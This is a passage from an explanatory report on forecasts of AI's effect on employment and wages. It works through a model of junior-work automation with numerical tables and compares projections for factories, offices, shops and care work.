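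AI could also reduce the number of future experts by automating the junior work through which people learn. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), in *Immiserizing Automation*, model a profession in which everyone must work as a junior before becoming a senior. In one version with convenient numbers, juniors earn 40,000 a year and seniors 60,000. Once machines can do junior work, junior pay falls to what the machine costs, and

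senior pay = 60,000 × (40,000 ÷ junior pay)^(2/3)

Seniors gain because each has more junior work to draw on. Suppose that people starting out value later pay at two-thirds of immediate pay.

| Cost of the machine | Junior pay | Senior pay | Value of the career at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No automation** | 40,000 | 60,000 | 80,000 |
| **10% below junior pay** | 36,000 | 64,400 | 78,900 |
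| **75% below junior pay** | 10,000 | 151,200 | 110,800 |

A machine that is only slightly cheaper than a junior worker makes the profession less attractive, even though total career pay rises a little. Some people who would have produced more in the profession choose work that pays more at the start, and the economy's output eventually falls. A much cheaper machine raises senior pay enough to attract people again.

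Asriyan and colleagues found that employment fell more in American industries where robots and software affected mainly junior occupations than in those where they affected senior ones. This fits the model, but the evidence concerns earlier technologies and does not show that total output fell. Autor and Thompson are more optimistic about training, and expect apprenticeships, simulators and programmes like medical residencies to replace lost junior jobs if experienced workers remain valuable enough.

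### The assumptions behind the disagreement

Acemoglu and Loebbing, Schmidt and colleagues, and Althoff and Reichardt all assume in their models that firms have a limited ability to substitute one task for another, with an elasticity of about 0.5, so this assumption does not explain why their forecasts differ.

The effects depend on how capable and cheap AI becomes. Schmidt and colleagues treat about a third of tasks as exposed to AI. In their model, AI costs fall 14 percent a year, or 78 percent over ten years, almost as much as equipment and software costs fell in the 36 years after 1980. Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would automate or greatly improve less than 5 percent of the economy within a decade. If he is right, any of the four patterns could be too small to notice. Autor and Thompson also consider a future in which machines do everything better and more cheaply than people.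 Labour now receives about 60 percent of income in industrialised economies, so who owned the machines would then matter more than which jobs people held. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still work in 2030, in jobs much like today's, but less certain about 2040.

**New expert tasks.** Neither Schmidt and colleagues nor Althoff and Reichardt include new tasks in their projections. If new tasks go mainly to graduates, as they have in the past, professional work would lose less than Schmidt and colleagues project. Middle-wage work would recover only if many of the new tasks went to people without degrees.

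Suppose AI lets each accountant do twice as much, and the price of accounting halves. Schmidt and colleagues use an elasticity of 1.34 between occupations, which implies that firms would buy about 2.5 times as much accounting and employ 27 percent more accountants. With an elasticity of 0.8, they would employ 13 percent fewer. A single elasticity for all occupations cannot capture reversals in demand like the one for bank tellers.

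Projections that manual workers will gain depend on machines remaining poor at physical tasks. Althoff and Reichardt predict that average pay will rise most in building cleaning and maintenance. By Acemoglu and Loebbing's reasoning, that rise would make cleaning robots more profitable, so these workers could face automation next.

### Factories, offices, shops and care

| | The middle keeps shrinking | Losses move up | The middle recovers | The lowest-paid lose most |
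|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Factories** | Fewer operators and assemblers | Production workers gain on office staff | Technicians take on harder repairs and design | Machines take over packing and handling |
| **Offices** | Fewer clerks, more managers | Fewer clerks, and less demand for managers and professionals | Staff without degrees do more legal, financial and coding work | Support staff lose, senior professionals gain |
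| **Shops** | Fewer sales staff, more low-paid stocking and delivery | Buyers and managers lose more than shelf stackers | Few expert tasks for staff to take on | Cashiers and stockers lose work or pay |
| **Care** | More low-paid aides | Aides and nurses gain on administrators | Nurses and aides do more skilled work | Aides lose if robots can do physical care |

*The entries apply each forecast's mechanism to the sector. The models do not all report results at this level.*

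Clerical work has the weakest prospects in most of these projections. In Althoff and Reichardt's moderate scenario, total pay falls in office and administrative support and in business and finance, although average wages rise across the economy. Total pay grows by about half in construction and in building cleaning and maintenance, and factory occupations also become more important. The prediction for factories assumes that better AI does not also make robots much cheaper or more capable. If it does, the loss of middle-paid factory work could continue.

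Automation's effect on retail jobs could reverse more than once. Software made warehouse jobs easier to enter, which Autor and Thompson say helped Amazon hire huge numbers of people. The company now aims to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots. The remaining jobs could become more technical and better paid, but there would be far fewer of them, and former shelf pickers might not qualify. Sales jobs that consist only of talking are more exposed to automation. Althoff and Reichardt classify all 12 of a telemarketer's tasks as automatable by AI.

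The forecasts disagree most about care. In the recovery Autor describes, nurses and aides could do more skilled work, if professional rules allow it and employers pay them more for it. If care aides continue to do only the physical work, an ageing population could create many more care jobs without raising their pay to the middle of the wage range. Acemoglu and Loebbing's AI simulation suggests that low-paid workers are the most vulnerable, but replacing care aides would require robots that can safely wash, lift and dress people for less than an aide's low wage.
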